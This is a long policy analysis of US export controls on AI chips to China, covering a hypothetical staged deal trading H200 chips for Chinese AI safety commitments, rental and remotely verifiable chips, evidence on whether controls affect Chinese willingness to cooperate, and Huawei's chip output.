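Protection of model weights is harder to verify, because an inspector who learns how well a laboratory protects its models also learns how to steal them, and Beijing would expect an American inspector to pass that information on. Tool maintenance is also complicated, because the Dutch government would have to approve work on ASML's machines.

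People who talk about trading chips for safety usually mean the last pair, which is the worst of the four. The United States would make a permanent concession in exchange for a promise that China could break quickly and perhaps secretly.

### An invented deal for 100,000 chips

One remedy is to deliver the chips slowly. When Trump approved H200 sales, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested limiting the number sold and using "each shipment as leverage", as the administration had done in the Middle East by announcing large deals and then releasing the chips gradually.

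American officials have also considered asking more of buyers who want more chips. The Indian Express's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes a March 2026 draft rule for worldwide chip sales. Some buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips could have avoided a licence by using software that stops the chips from working as a cluster. Buyers of up to 100,000 would have needed assurances from their government, and buyers of up to 200,000 might have had to accept visits from American officials. The administration withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to a Fudan University commentary. The conditions concerned security, smuggling and investment in the United States, but a similar scale could work for AI safety.

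Suppose the United States agreed to sell China 100,000 H200s over two years, in four instalments of 25,000. No government has proposed such a deal. China would begin a new safety commitment every six months while keeping the earlier ones, and at the end of each period the United States would ship an instalment if it was satisfied with China's compliance. An H200 has a TPP (the American measure of a chip's processing power) of 15,824, so the whole sale would total about 1.58 billion TPP. Each instalment would total about 396 million, or 33 times the 12 million at which BIS's November rule starts to require licences for data centres abroad.

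The table adds an invented number of points that China loses by keeping all its current commitments for six months. On the same scale, 25,000 chips are worth 10 points to China.

| Stage | New commitment | Cost of all commitments | China holds afterwards | TPP delivered so far | United States still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warn of serious incidents | 1 | 25,000 chips | 396 million | 75,000 chips |
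| 2 | Share tests and results | 3 | 50,000 chips | 791 million | 50,000 chips |
| 3 | Let inspectors check weight security | 7 | 75,000 chips | 1,187 million | 25,000 chips |
| 4 | Limit the size of training runs | 15 | 100,000 chips | 1,582 million | No chips |

China gains a net 9 points in the first stage, 7 in the second and 3 in the third. In the fourth, it would give up 15 points for chips worth 10. It would therefore do best to leave after the third stage, with 75,000 chips and no further obligations. The United States would by then have received 18 months of incident warnings, a year of shared testing and six months of inspections, but no limit on training.

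Equal instalments give China too many chips for the easy commitments. If the instalments were instead 10,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 50,000 chips, worth 4, 6, 10 and 20 points, China would gain 3 points in each of the first three stages and 5 in the last. It would also have more reason to keep to the training limit. Breaking the limit in secret would save China 8 points but put 20 at risk, so it would gain from cheating only if inspectors had less than a 40 per cent chance of catching it (8 divided by 20).

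But now the United States has a reason to cheat. By the end of the fourth stage, China has done everything it promised and is still waiting for half the chips. A US president who already had the test results and inspection reports could refuse to send the remaining chips. After the reversals over the H20 and H200, Beijing would probably ask for more chips at the start, which would again let China profit by leaving early.

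The deal also gives China nothing for keeping its commitments after the last chips arrive. China would then lose 15 points every six months by keeping them, so on these numbers the United States gets a training limit that lasts half a year. Washington could foresee this, so when the last instalment fell due it would have no further cooperation to protect and a strong reason to withhold the chips. China, expecting that, would not begin the fourth commitment, and the same reasoning would then apply to the third. Real governments also care about their reputations and may have other business to protect, so a deal would not necessarily collapse this way. Still, an exchange meant to last for years has to include something that China keeps receiving and could lose.

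There are two further practical problems. H200s will be worth less to China by the second year because better chips will be on sale, so it might be better for a contract to specify a class of chip than a particular model. The first 25,000 chips may also matter most, since they are enough on their own for a serious training cluster.

### Computing power that Washington can withdraw

Rented computing could solve part of this problem. If the United States stops exporting chips, buyers still have their old ones, and Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, estimates that they take a few years to feel the loss. If Chinese developers worked entirely on American cloud services, he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, "you could press a button and shut that all off". Mallaby, his interviewer, asked how anyone could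 do that without knowing which accounts were Chinese.

The customer checks in BIS's remote-access rule partly address his objection, at least for data centres abroad. Under the same rule, the bureau could license large rentals for Chinese companies that meet safety conditions, and renew the licences each year only if the companies still comply. China would then risk losing access to that computing power for as long as the deal lasted.

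Some of China's gains would still be permanent, because a company that trains a model on rented chips keeps the model after it loses the chips. Renting also gives Washington more power than selling does, because Washington could end access during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. Beijing is wary of depending on American supplies, so it would presumably value a rented chip well below one it owned.

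Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, suggests how much large-scale rental might reduce the American advantage in computing capacity. If Chinese companies could rent through the big American cloud providers, capacity in the United States would peak in 2027 at seven times what the Chinese companies have available. With strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, and no H200 sales, the ratio that year would be 12. The ratios for 2030 depend mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows. If it grows quickly, renting would reduce the American advantage that year from five times to three, but if it grows slowly, the advantage would fall from 17 times to five. Washington would therefore want much more in return for rental if it expected Chinese chipmakers to struggle.

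Another possibility is to sell chips whose location can be checked remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel no faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help detect smuggling, but a chip in its approved location can still train a forbidden model. To make a sale reversible, the chip would also have to stop working unless the seller regularly renewed its permission, and Chinese buyers would have obvious reasons to distrust a chip that Americans could switch off. O'Keefe thinks such hardware is promising but notes that nobody yet knows how well it would withstand a well-resourced government trying to defeat it.

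### Whether the exchange would make AI safer

One objection is that China should control dangerous AI for its own sake, so Washington would be giving up chips for something it could get without a trade. The Wire China's interviewer put a version of this to Mallaby, asking why the US should negotiate if Chinese companies are going to stop publishing their most powerful models anyway. Mallaby agreed that China would probably restrict any model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, because it would threaten China's own networks. But he thought Beijing might still let companies export open-weight versions, which would mostly cause trouble in the West.

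That is a good answer, and it suggests which commitments are worth exchanging chips for. China already has its own reasons to warn of incidents, and has agreed to a channel for doing so without receiving any chips. The first instalment of chips in the hypothetical deal would therefore be mostly wasted. Limits on training and on the export of powerful models are better commitments to seek, because China would give up more by accepting them and other countries would benefit more.

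A more serious objection is that the chips would strengthen the country whose AI the United States fears most. McGuire says Biden's team considered cooperating with China on AI but rejected it because they thought managing the technology jointly would be "profoundly more risky" than having a large American lead. They also doubted China's good faith, because Beijing sees arms control as a way the United States defeated the Soviet Union. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Sullivan said frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender". In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026), Bresnick fears that Trump's technological détente with Beijing may already be sacrificing long-term advantage for short-term stability.

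The risk of an exchange depends on its size. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the United States has between 9 and 12 times as much AI computing power as China, and that the January rule could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s. The hypothetical deal would use 5 per cent of that. They want American policy to protect the overall ratio rather than just keep China a generation behind, and a negotiator could write such a ratio into an exchange. A small sale with safety conditions would then be less risky than the large unconditional ones that Washington has already approved. This reply works against the Trump administration's policy, but it won't persuade someone who wants to stop the sales altogether.

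The case for trading chips for safety commitments should carry more weight with people who want AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slowdown, and the last step of his plan is global coordination. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China so that it can't overtake the United States and its allies during the slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will refuse to stay in second place, Amodei's plan needs either a threat strong enough to change China's mind or something to offer. Chips are an obvious candidate, but supplying them would narrow the lead that he thinks makes the slowdown safe. Renting computing power to China looks like the best compromise, because Washington could withdraw access if China sped up.

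Verification is the hardest problem. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby that the nuclear comparison is poor because a nuclear weapon looks fundamentally different from a civilian reactor, while the same AI can have both harmless and harmful uses. A treaty would struggle to define what it forbids. Strict limits on training would also require inspectors to look for very small facilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and have about a fiftieth of the computing power at which the BIS threshold for remote access is set.

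Supporters can reply that an exchange doesn't have to start with training limits. Washington could begin with commitments that leave evidence, such as published test results, and offer little until inspectors had shown they could verify more. It might help to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to each leading AI company, as Amodei's plan proposes. Evaluators inside a Chinese laboratory could see whether it was following its own safety rules and how large its training runs were. Beijing would probably regard Americans in that role as spies, though it might accept experts from a third country. It would probably also ask for the same access to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Washington would have to decide whether Chinese cooperation was worth both that access and the chips.

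## Whether denial makes China more or less willing to cooperate

China might cooperate more on AI safety if Washington relaxed the controls, which is the premise of proposals to trade chips for safety commitments. But the controls could also be one of the reasons China wants to talk about AI safety at all. Or they could matter much less than trade, Taiwan and Chinese officials' views of AI's risks. These possibilities imply different Chinese responses to a new restriction.

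### Three hypotheses

The refusal hypothesis is that denying China chips makes it less willing to cooperate. A government will distrust safety proposals from a country that is trying to hold it back, and it may withhold cooperation to get the restrictions lifted. It also has a reputation to protect, since giving way under pressure once can invite more pressure in the next dispute. If this hypothesis is right, China is likely to cancel or delay AI talks after new controls and offer more after Washington loosens them.

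The limits hypothesis is that denying China chips makes it more interested in an agreement, because a country that expects to lose a race has reason to want everyone to slow down. If it is correct, China will ask for limits on the most powerful AI when the controls hurt, and lose interest as it catches up.

A shortage of chips should make China favor an equal cap on both countries' computing power but oppose a freeze at current levels. Suppose the United States has ten units of AI computing power and China has one, which is within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate. Under a freeze, China would stay far behind for as long as the agreement lasted. If instead each country were capped at five units, the United States would have to switch off half its chips, while China could increase its computing power fivefold.

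The wider-relations hypothesis is that AI cooperation depends mostly on what the two leaders want from each other and on how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is. If it is right, AI talks should advance when relations improve and stop when they sour, regardless of US chip policy at the time. China should also take some safety measures at home without any American concession. This hypothesis is the easiest to defend because some event in the wider relationship can explain almost any outcome. It deserves credit only for definite predictions, such as that talks will continue after a new chip rule but stop after a quarrel over Taiwan.

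### What followed each change in the controls

The table pairs each major change in the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools with the next step the two governments took together on AI. It leaves out the restrictions on chip-design software, which lasted only about a month in 2025.

| Date | Change in American controls | Next joint step on AI | Gap | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
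| October 2022 | First chip rule | Woodside, November 2023: leaders back expert talks | 13 months | China had broken off military talks over Taiwan |
| October 2023 | Broader definition of an advanced chip | Woodside | About a month | Senior officials had resumed visits that summer |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more foreign-made tools | Beijing, May 2026: plan for AI talks | 17 months | Biden was about to leave office |
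| January 2025 | Foundry rule and AI Diffusion Rule | Beijing | 16 months | Trump took office |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Beijing | 13 months | Tariffs passed 100 per cent on both sides |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Beijing | 10 months | The two sides had just made a deal on rare earths |
| December 2025 | H200 sales announced | Beijing | 5 months | The Busan truce was in force |
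| November 2026 | Licences required for remote access | Shenzhen: reported understanding on military AI | 3 days | The truce was due to expire in January |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the Beijing summit that the United States and China would start talking about AI and set up a protocol to keep the strongest models away from "non-state actors", according to *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026).

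Xi endorsed expert talks on AI in autumn 2023, about a month after Washington extended the chip controls in October. This seems to count against the hypothesis that the controls make China refuse to cooperate, but the two sides had probably done much of the preparation before the October rule came out. In August, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had already found Chinese officials receptive to talking about AI safety.

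The Geneva meeting in May 2024 fits the refusal hypothesis better. Chinese delegates spent much of it complaining about the controls, and the two governments held no more formal AI talks in the following two years. However, it is unclear which side let the talks lapse. Six months after Geneva, Xi agreed to the statement on nuclear weapons in Lima. The United States then changed presidents and began a trade war, which could have ended the talks without any Chinese decision to punish Washington over chips.

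Washington twice tightened the controls soon after an agreement. The December 2024 rule came out the month after Lima, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 came less than two months after the presidents agreed on the AI dialogue in Washington. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that cooperating on AI does not protect them from new restrictions. If the refusal hypothesis is right, they should have become less cooperative each time. The two governments took no further step for a year and a half after Lima, which fits the hypothesis, but the change of president explains the gap equally well. After the remote-access rule, Xi met Trump as planned.

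Washington's decisions to allow some chip sales in 2025 produced no quick response from China on AI either. They are a poor test of whether relaxing controls makes China more cooperative, because China did not much want what it got. The H20 decision restored access to a chip that Chinese companies had been able to buy until April. Beijing resisted the H200 at first, then let a small number of companies buy limited quantities, according to The Korea Times. Nobody has yet seen how China would respond if Washington relaxed a control that Beijing badly wanted removed.

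The table is weak evidence that restrictions do no harm to cooperation, because chance alone would produce a similar result. Washington tightened the controls six times, and a joint step on AI followed within two months on two of those occasions. Counting Geneva, Lima and the Washington summit, the two governments took six steps on AI in the 50 months after October 2022. A two-month period beginning on a random date would have contained at least one of them about 24 per cent of the time. Of six random dates, an average of 1.4 would therefore have been followed by a step within two months (6 × 0.24).

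If the limit is six months instead of two, the chance that a random date is followed by a step rises to about 60 per cent, and the expected number of controls followed by one rises to 3.6, while the actual number is still two. The controls look slightly helpful over two months and slightly harmful over six, but both differences could easily be luck. The two permissions are even weaker evidence, because there is a better than even chance that neither of two random dates would be followed by a step within two months.

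US officials also choose when to issue new controls. If they avoid spoiling promising meetings, they will tend to issue controls when little diplomacy is under way, or just after an agreement, when the next one is far off. Long periods without an agreement will then follow the controls even if the controls did not cause them.

### The rule of November 2026

Because there are so few cases, the details of each matter more than the count, and the latest looks like the clearest exception to the refusal hypothesis. Three days after BIS released the remote-access rule, and two days after China's ministries condemned it, Xi told Trump that their countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" on the dangers of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same meeting produced the understanding on military AI that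 Bessent reported. The rule also mattered to China. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* says that the latest restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models.

The evidence for the military understanding is rather thin. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Bessent had pushed for the new rule, so he had an interest in showing that it had done no damage. He told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. It would help if both governments saw it that way, but only the US has said so publicly.

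Work on the understanding had also begun before the rule. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent already expected the two countries to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). To refuse in Shenzhen, Xi would have had to abandon, at three days' notice, a topic already on the agenda of a summit he was hosting. He did not, which shows that a new restriction will not necessarily make China drop something almost finished. China might still have been unwilling to begin something new that week.

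Beijing may not have seen the rule as a deliberate change of American policy. Rush Doshi, who was director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, attributed it to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times said Beijing had been preparing for tougher restrictions since Huang's downfall. Because Chinese officials expected the rule and could blame it on a scandal, they had less reason to retaliate against Trump than if it had been unprovoked.

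In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi also got a statement from Trump that the United States "does not support 'Taiwan independence'". Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that this was an important part of the talks. Xi could well have cared more about that statement than about Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

The AI dialogue due to follow the summit is a better test than the summit itself. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade consultations. By early December, neither had announced that it took place. The dialogue deals with testing and incident reporting in more detail than presidents can, and eleven days would have given Beijing time to decide how to respond to the rule. If China withdrew because of the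 chips, that would be the best evidence for the refusal hypothesis since Geneva. A postponement for ordinary reasons, or a session that both sides kept quiet, would mean much less.

China was still angry after the summit. On 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", in the words of Gulf News' headline. Hours earlier, Huang had told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

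### Taiwan and the talks that China broke off

Beijing is willing to break off talks on one subject because of a dispute over another. In August 2022, for example, it broke off military and climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore the military talks, according to KPBS.

These dates count against the idea that the chip controls determine how willing China is to talk. China suspended the military talks two months before the first chip rule and agreed to resume them a month after Washington tightened that rule. The visit to Taiwan caused the suspension, and a gradual improvement in relations, helped by informal discussions between experts, ended it.

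The climate talks suggest that a shared danger may not protect the AI dialogue from other disputes. Climate change threatens both countries, and China had its own reasons to discuss it, but Beijing still suspended the talks in protest over Taiwan. It also suspended military talks, which reduce the chance of an accidental war that China presumably does not want either. Chinese leaders seem to have judged that a pause would do them little harm, or that it would worry the Americans more than it worried them.

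China has not announced the suspension of any AI talks over chips, but for most of the period since 2022 it had no regular AI talks to suspend. Chip controls also differ from a provocation such as a visit by the Speaker of the House, which happens on a single day, so a government that wants to object has to do so at once. The controls have built up over four years, so China could respond more gradually, by sending less senior officials or by telling the Americans less, which outsiders would find hard to see.

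Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that Taiwan is a more dangerous subject than chips. He asked the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid "major disruptions" to relations. The readout contains no comparable warning about chips. A crisis over Taiwan would probably damage the AI dialogue more than another rule like November's, even if Washington had relaxed every chip control by then.

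### Whether a country that is behind wants limits

Bessent gave a version of the limits hypothesis in Beijing in May 2026. In an interview reported by Avcioglu, he said the United States could have "wholesome discussions with the Chinese on AI" because it was ahead. He doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead of the United States. The controls help preserve that lead, so on this view they also help the talks.

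His remark may be better evidence of American attitudes than of Chinese ones. Kyle Chan, the Brookings fellow, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions about AI. If Chan is right, the controls can make talks easier by reassuring Washington, even if they leave Beijing's willingness unchanged or somewhat reduced. This benefit may be limited, since Chan also thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

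The best argument that denial could change China's position starts from Chris McGuire's suspicion that China will accept little because it believes it can catch up. If the controls widened the gap until Chinese leaders gave up hope of catching up, they might want an agreement that restrains the country in the lead. On this argument, denial has not yet made China interested in limits because there has not been enough of it.

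China's behaviour so far gives this hypothesis little support. In Geneva, its delegates complained about the controls and expressed a preference for the United Nations, but apparently did not propose limiting the strongest models. When American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, the idea "did not go over well in China", KPBS reported. That reaction is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears, because a general slowdown resembles the freeze in the numerical example, which would leave China behind. A cap that the United States would reach long before China did would be a fairer test, but Beijing does not seem to have asked for one.

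The timing also fits poorly with the hypothesis. Chinese interest in AI safety grew during 2025 and 2026, when Beijing was becoming more confident in its own chips. If China had wanted limits only because it was losing, its interest should have fallen as its prospects improved. However, AI systems also became much more capable over the same period, which could have alarmed Chinese officials enough to hide any such decline.

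If a wider gap convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they could put more money into their own chips, steal more technology or threaten American interests elsewhere. Being behind would not necessarily make them want a treaty, particularly with a country they suspect of using AI safety to hold them back.

### What Chinese experts tell outsiders

The opinions of Chinese experts would help to distinguish between these explanations, but most of the evidence is second-hand. The most useful account, a KPBS report, quotes four Americans who have taken part in Track Two talks. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins and the think tank New America, attended several talks in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" about AI, despite the friction between the two governments over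 chips.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, said that China sees itself as an underdog in AI, but that he had noticed a change in attitude as the technology advanced. He paraphrased the new attitude as an admission that China still lags in places, "but AI is too important not to have these dialogues." In his account, Chinese participants treat being behind as a reason to stay away from talks, but come because the danger outweighs it. This counts against the limits hypothesis and is closer to what the refusal and wider-relations hypotheses predict, with concern about AI overcoming resentment.

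The accounts also suggest that many Chinese participants define the problem differently. According to KPBS, Americans tend to worry about cyberattacks and loss of control, while the Chinese side thinks about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Participants who see dependence on foreign chips as one of the dangers of AI would naturally raise export controls at a meeting on AI safety. American delegates may take this as a change of subject, even though their counterparts consider it the main issue.

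None of this measures how willing China is to cooperate. KPBS does not report how many Chinese experts attended, how the organisers chose them or what each said. People who think talking to Americans is pointless are unlikely to go to such meetings, and those who do go have reason to be polite to their guests. Mallaby's 30 or so conversations in China, which helped change his mind about the controls, have the same weakness.

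Chinese scholars' views are harder to interpret when they speak in public. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that the two sides had to manage their differences over the November rule to prevent further deterioration, and that the United States should take concrete steps to deal with the problem it had created. This is very close to the official position, as one would expect in a Communist Party newspaper. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less diplomatic. In comments carried by NDTV, he called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not alter America's choice to compete with China. He also thought the aftermath of Huang's fall could still greatly escalate the technology dispute.

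A survey experiment could give better evidence. Researchers could ask several hundred Chinese AI specialists whether they would share safety test results with Americans, after reminding a randomly chosen half of them about the latest chip rule. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the controls affect them. Researchers would still learn little about the opinion of Xi, which matters most, and Chinese specialists might not feel free to answer honestly.

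### Safety measures that China takes for its own reasons

China has taken some steps that did not depend on American concessions. Shanghai AI Lab developed its tests for extreme risks while the controls were in force, and Chinese papers on frontier safety became more common. Gulf News reports that Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking.

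Limits on the export of powerful models seemed to be among the safety commitments most worth trading chips for. If this proposal becomes law and covers models whose weights anyone can download, Washington will get part of what Mallaby wanted without offering chips in return.

It may be too early to call this a success. The proposal is not yet a rule, and Beijing's purpose may be to keep valuable data and technology in China. Beijing could also use a new power to restrict AI tools as leverage, as it did with its restrictions on rare earths. Even a sincere safety rule would not be cooperation, because China could enforce it without telling the United States anything about its models. American negotiators also want information about tests and accidents.

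In November 2026, China agreed with Australia to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Australia does not make the leading AI chips, so it has little to withhold. If American controls were the main obstacle to cooperation, China might be expected to promise Australia much more than it promises the United States. But it agreed to exchange views, much as it did with Washington. The comparison is rough, since Australia also has far less to offer on frontier AI, and Beijing may simply have wanted a result for the prime minister's visit.

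### Which hypothesis fits best

The wider-relations hypothesis best explains when the two governments take steps on AI. Five of their six joint steps came at meetings between the presidents, and the other, Geneva, carried out a decision made at one. This is partly because governments save announcements for summits. But a president who wanted to punish the other side over chips could decline to announce anything, and Xi has not done so at any of the three summits of 2026.

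The Chinese readouts also present AI as one part of a general effort to improve relations. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asks the two sides to lengthen their list of areas of cooperation and shorten their list of problems. He then mentions AI safety, after trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. In the same account, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. As one item on such a list, AI cooperation will probably go well only while the leaders want good news.

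Both leaders had reasons to want good news in late 2026. The truce was about to expire, and the Board of Trade they created in May had first met only on 13 November, according to Ng. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that the presidents wanted to strengthen their personal ties before the new US Congress took office in January. He expected Democrats to press the administration for stricter chip controls. If Yang is right, the prospect of stricter controls gave Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump, at least while it thought he could hold them back.

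There is a good case for a more careful version of the refusal hypothesis, in which a new chip control damages AI talks by damaging the wider US–China relationship. If the countermeasures that China's Commerce Ministry threatened in November broke the truce, the AI dialogue would probably suffer, and the chip rule would be the cause. The controls already in force when the leaders made the truce pose less of this risk, because Beijing accepted the truce despite them.

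Export controls may also explain why China offers so little once talks begin. Its commitments so far have been undemanding, and it can meet them without revealing how good its models are. If China seriously shared test results, American officials would learn which Chinese laboratories were doing well, and the same government decides which of them may buy or rent chips. The controls therefore give China a specific reason to limit what it shares, however its leaders feel about cooperating. The record cannot confirm this, because China might guard the same information just as closely without controls. Americans have also been cautious about what they share.

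The limits hypothesis has the least support, although it might still prove correct if the gap between the two countries grew much wider. For now, Chinese leaders do not act as if they want a way out of a race.

Denying China chips has not so far stopped it from talking about AI, and two decisions to let it buy them did not visibly make it more willing to cooperate. Relaxing the controls generally would probably improve the mood and might make the talks last longer, but there is little reason to expect that this alone would produce specific safety measures. If Washington wanted those, it would have to ask for them in return for the chips, and Beijing would have to want the chips enough to agree.

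## What access to American chips is still worth to China

In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing may therefore not concede much in exchange for access to more of them.

A concession is worth the computing power it would add to what China would have anyway. Chinese companies can already use domestic accelerators (AI chips designed in China), smuggled chips, rented chips and whatever they can buy under existing licences. If Washington licensed another 600,000 H200s and Beijing kept those out too, the concession would add no computing power, however much Chinese companies wanted the chips.

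### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei is the leading Chinese chip designer. Its current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower, cheaper memory, and the 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has faster memory. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, puts the processor's speed at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). That gives a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's.

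| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the H200 | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | about 12,700 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The 950 has a lower TPP than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of the year before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire took this as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make powerful chips at home. He also cites DeepSeek's researchers, who found that the 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, although its TPP is 80 per cent as high. Software accounts for some of the difference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek once tried to train a model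 on Huawei's chips with Huawei engineers on hand, but failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

TPP understates how well the 950 runs finished models that use 4-bit numbers. The 950 has a 4-bit mode that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second. The H200 has no such mode, so it handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, at about 1,979 trillion. A company could therefore get about the same processing speed from either chip for this work, though the 950PR's memory would often slow it down. Training a new model is harder on Huawei's chips, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks.

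### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output have been unreliable. In mid-2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 400,000, and tested his argument against an "aggressive" case of 800,000. Tom's Hardware reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, close to McGuire's aggressive case.

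It did not change his conclusion, because 800,000 Huawei chips had only about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Many of them contained parts that Huawei may not be able to get again. Huawei had bought processors from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through a shell company, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American control on it took effect.

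Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, and UDN reports that the Wall Street Journal's sources gave the same number. Their combined computing power would equal about 880,000 H100s. (An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same TPP, though the H100 has slower memory.) That would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or 6 per cent if every uncertainty favoured Huawei. McGuire's two cases for the year come to about 2 and 4 per cent. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate, 1 to 2 per cent of American production, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. McGuire and Feith both want to keep the controls, but Epoch's more detailed model gives a similar answer.

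Huawei is limited partly by yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. A single defect can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to contain one. In an example from Epoch, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent, but an 800-square-millimetre chip made with the same density of defects has a yield of only 12 per cent. The same formula gives a yield of about 18 per cent for the 910C's processors, at about 665 square millimetres each, and 35 per cent for the 950's, at 400. The smaller design would therefore give Huawei more than three times as many working processors per wafer. The 70 per cent figure is only an assumption, but the calculation suggests why Huawei accepted a weaker chip.

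The controls also keep ASML's best lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's chips, has to expose the same layer several times on older machines, which is slower and riskier. It fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Analysts cited by UDN think China will need at least ten years, and perhaps fifty, to match today's best machines. In the meantime, Chinese chipmakers plan to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, raising advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030.

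For now memory is a tighter limit than either. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to make Huawei's processors. But a training chip is of little use without HBM, and Epoch expects China to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will contain Chinese HBM, and half will use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026.

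The shortage is already raising prices. In September, sources told Reuters that Chinese chip companies had raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, compared with the $20,000 Epoch had assumed. At the new price, a 950DT costs nearly as much as a B300, which Epoch puts at roughly $40,000, but has only about 15 per cent of the processing power.

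### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers have probably supplied a large part of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached the country illegally through 2025. The lower figure is close to what Epoch could trace through indictments and press investigations. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

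ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts legal purchases from foreign companies below that, at over 460,000 H100-equivalents. These include about 1.5 million H20s, which count for only 224,000 because the H20 is so weak at training. A companion ChinaTalk analysis estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on what Chinese companies seem to use. Another analyst had reached almost the same figure from supply, though the companion analysis concedes that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

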